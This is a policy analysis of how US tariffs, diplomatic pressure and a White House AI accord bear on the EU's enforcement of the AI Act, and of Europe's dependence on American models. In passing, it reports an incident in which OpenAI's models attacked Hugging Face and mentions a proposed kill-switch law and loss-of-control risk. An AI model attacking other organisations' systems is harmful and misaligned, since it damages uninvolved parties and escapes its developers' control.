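In July the United States imposed new tariffs of at least 10 per cent on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. The stated reason was weak enforcement of bans on goods made with forced labour, and the tariffs were not a response to the Google fines. They replaced temporary tariffs that Trump had introduced after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones.

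In November, Greer proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, this time because of excess manufacturing capacity. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the proposal is not final and that hearings will begin on 25 January 2027. The investigation behind it started on 11 March, eight and a half months before the proposal. At that pace, an investigation into digital rules that began in December 2026 could lead to a proposal by late August 2027, before the Commission would normally decide an AI Act case. Washington could then threaten a specific tariff while the case was still open.

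Washington's clearest act of retaliation over digital rules was diplomatic. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act, and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

#### What the EU conceded

The EU has made concessions on tariffs. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved the EU's side of the 2025 trade deal by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). EU governments then adopted two regulations to carry out the EU's tariff commitments (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*). Neither step changed the EU's digital laws.

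The Commission has also agreed to discuss the Digital Markets Act with Washington. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying in April that the two sides were doing so "really for the first time ever". Euronews (2026) reported the same month that the EU had begun to emphasise areas of cooperation rather than fines, but the Commission still fined Google three months later.

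It is less clear whether American pressure influenced the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Eunews (2025) saw the original proposal, published days before Lutnick's visit, as a gesture towards American multinationals. But European companies had also asked for a delay, and the final law left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, officials in Brussels privately thought that open American attacks made deregulation harder, because European leaders did not want to appear to give in. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, writes that the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 also hardened European politicians' attitudes.

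Pressure may affect the timing of enforcement more than the law itself. In September 2025, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up the antitrust fine on Google for a few days while the EU waited for lower American tariffs on cars. The Commission could also respond to pressure by never opening a case, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

An AI safety case might provoke less anger than a competition case. The OpenAI incident harmed Hugging Face, another American company, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress responded by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act. According to The Next Web, the bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026) reports that Virkkunen played down the gap between the EU and the United States on technology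 rules in September, pointing to the role of American courts. But Trump complained in July about European fines on American companies, and a fine on OpenAI would be another.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The White House has since set deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

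The audits could help the AI Office because they will create new records. The Commission could use Article 91 to request an auditor's report and the company's response to it. If an auditor warned in February that a test environment was insecure and the company did nothing until June, the Commission would have good evidence of negligence. The records could be especially useful in enforcing the Act against Meta, which has not signed the Code of Practice.

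Companies may also use the accord to resist European requests. They could argue that a second review of the same controls is disproportionate, or that an auditor's report is confidential. The US government could object that the EU is using a voluntary American scheme to gather evidence for fining American companies. If companies expect the AI Office to request the reports, they may ask their auditors to put less in writing.

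An audit under the accord would not settle whether a company complied with the AI Act. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures, but the Commission would still have to decide whether those procedures reduce systemic risk enough. The company also chooses and hires the auditor, so the Commission would struggle to appoint the same firm as an independent expert. Mistral and the Chinese developers are not among the six companies, so the AI Office could not use these audits to compare all the developers it supervises.

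In early 2027, the Commission should ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor will examine and whether the auditor will write a report. Asking would not commit the Commission to anything, and the answers would show which reports are worth requesting.

### Early enforcement and its critics

In July 2026, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen. The signatories asked them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares, and argued that the whole system's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and suggested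 starting with cyber risks. She also warned it not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible incident had occurred.

Touzet's six months end in early February 2027. The X case suggests that the AI Office could not issue a fine by then, but it could answer her concern by opening proceedings or evaluating a model.

Some members of the European Parliament also want faster action. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission knew by then, so his complaint is partly that the Commission did not inform the Parliament. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said that with its new phase the law "enters the geopolitical stage".

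Industry is divided. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the Act's duties on models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack. Its members often buy models from the large developers, so they gain more from safety information and pay less for producing it.

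American companies have left much of the argument to their government. Google said in July that it had worked hard to comply with the Digital Markets Act, and thanked the administration for its engagement. ITIF, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues that the law discriminates against American firms and that Washington should have a Section 301 case ready if talks fail.

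Others fear that if compliance becomes slow or unpredictable, developers may launch in Europe last or withhold their most capable models. ENISA's long wait for Mythos showed how delayed access could affect security, but much of that wait came from Anthropic's own limits on access and the American export controls, which weaker European enforcement would not have removed.

### Europe's dependence on foreign models

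Because Europe depends on American models, American developers and their government could retaliate without tariffs by cutting off access. Mistral is the only European developer with a comparable range of models, and The Next Web judges that Europe has no industry-leading alternative. Lagodinsky said that Europe still lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives". A European hospital or software company that lost its model would be affected the same day, while a fine on the developer may take years.

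A single company's threat to leave would be fairly weak, though, because its European customers could switch to a rival. If Anthropic left, for example, OpenAI and Google would readily take on its customers.

The US government could do more damage because it can restrict several companies' models at once. But that would also deprive American developers of a large market and push European companies towards Chinese open-weight models, a shift many in Washington want to prevent. A threat to cut off access is therefore most believable if the cutoff would be brief or cover only the most dangerous models, as the June controls did.

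Washington can also put pressure on European companies that sell in the United States. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative named SAP, DHL, Capgemini and Mistral among the companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Restrictions on Mistral would hurt the company Europe most needs if it wants to depend less on American models.

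The EU could retaliate with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows it to restrict trade, services and access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. It also has leverage through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced AI chips. Using either against the United States would start a much larger dispute than any AI Act case, so they are more useful for deterring an extreme threat than for defending an ordinary fine.

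Dependence also limits what the Commission can credibly threaten. An order to withdraw a model is much harder to defend when one developer is far ahead than when European customers can choose between several comparable models. Open-weight models offer some protection against losing an American supplier, but many of the best ones come from Moonshot and other Chinese developers. Strict enforcement against those developers could therefore leave European companies more dependent on the United States.
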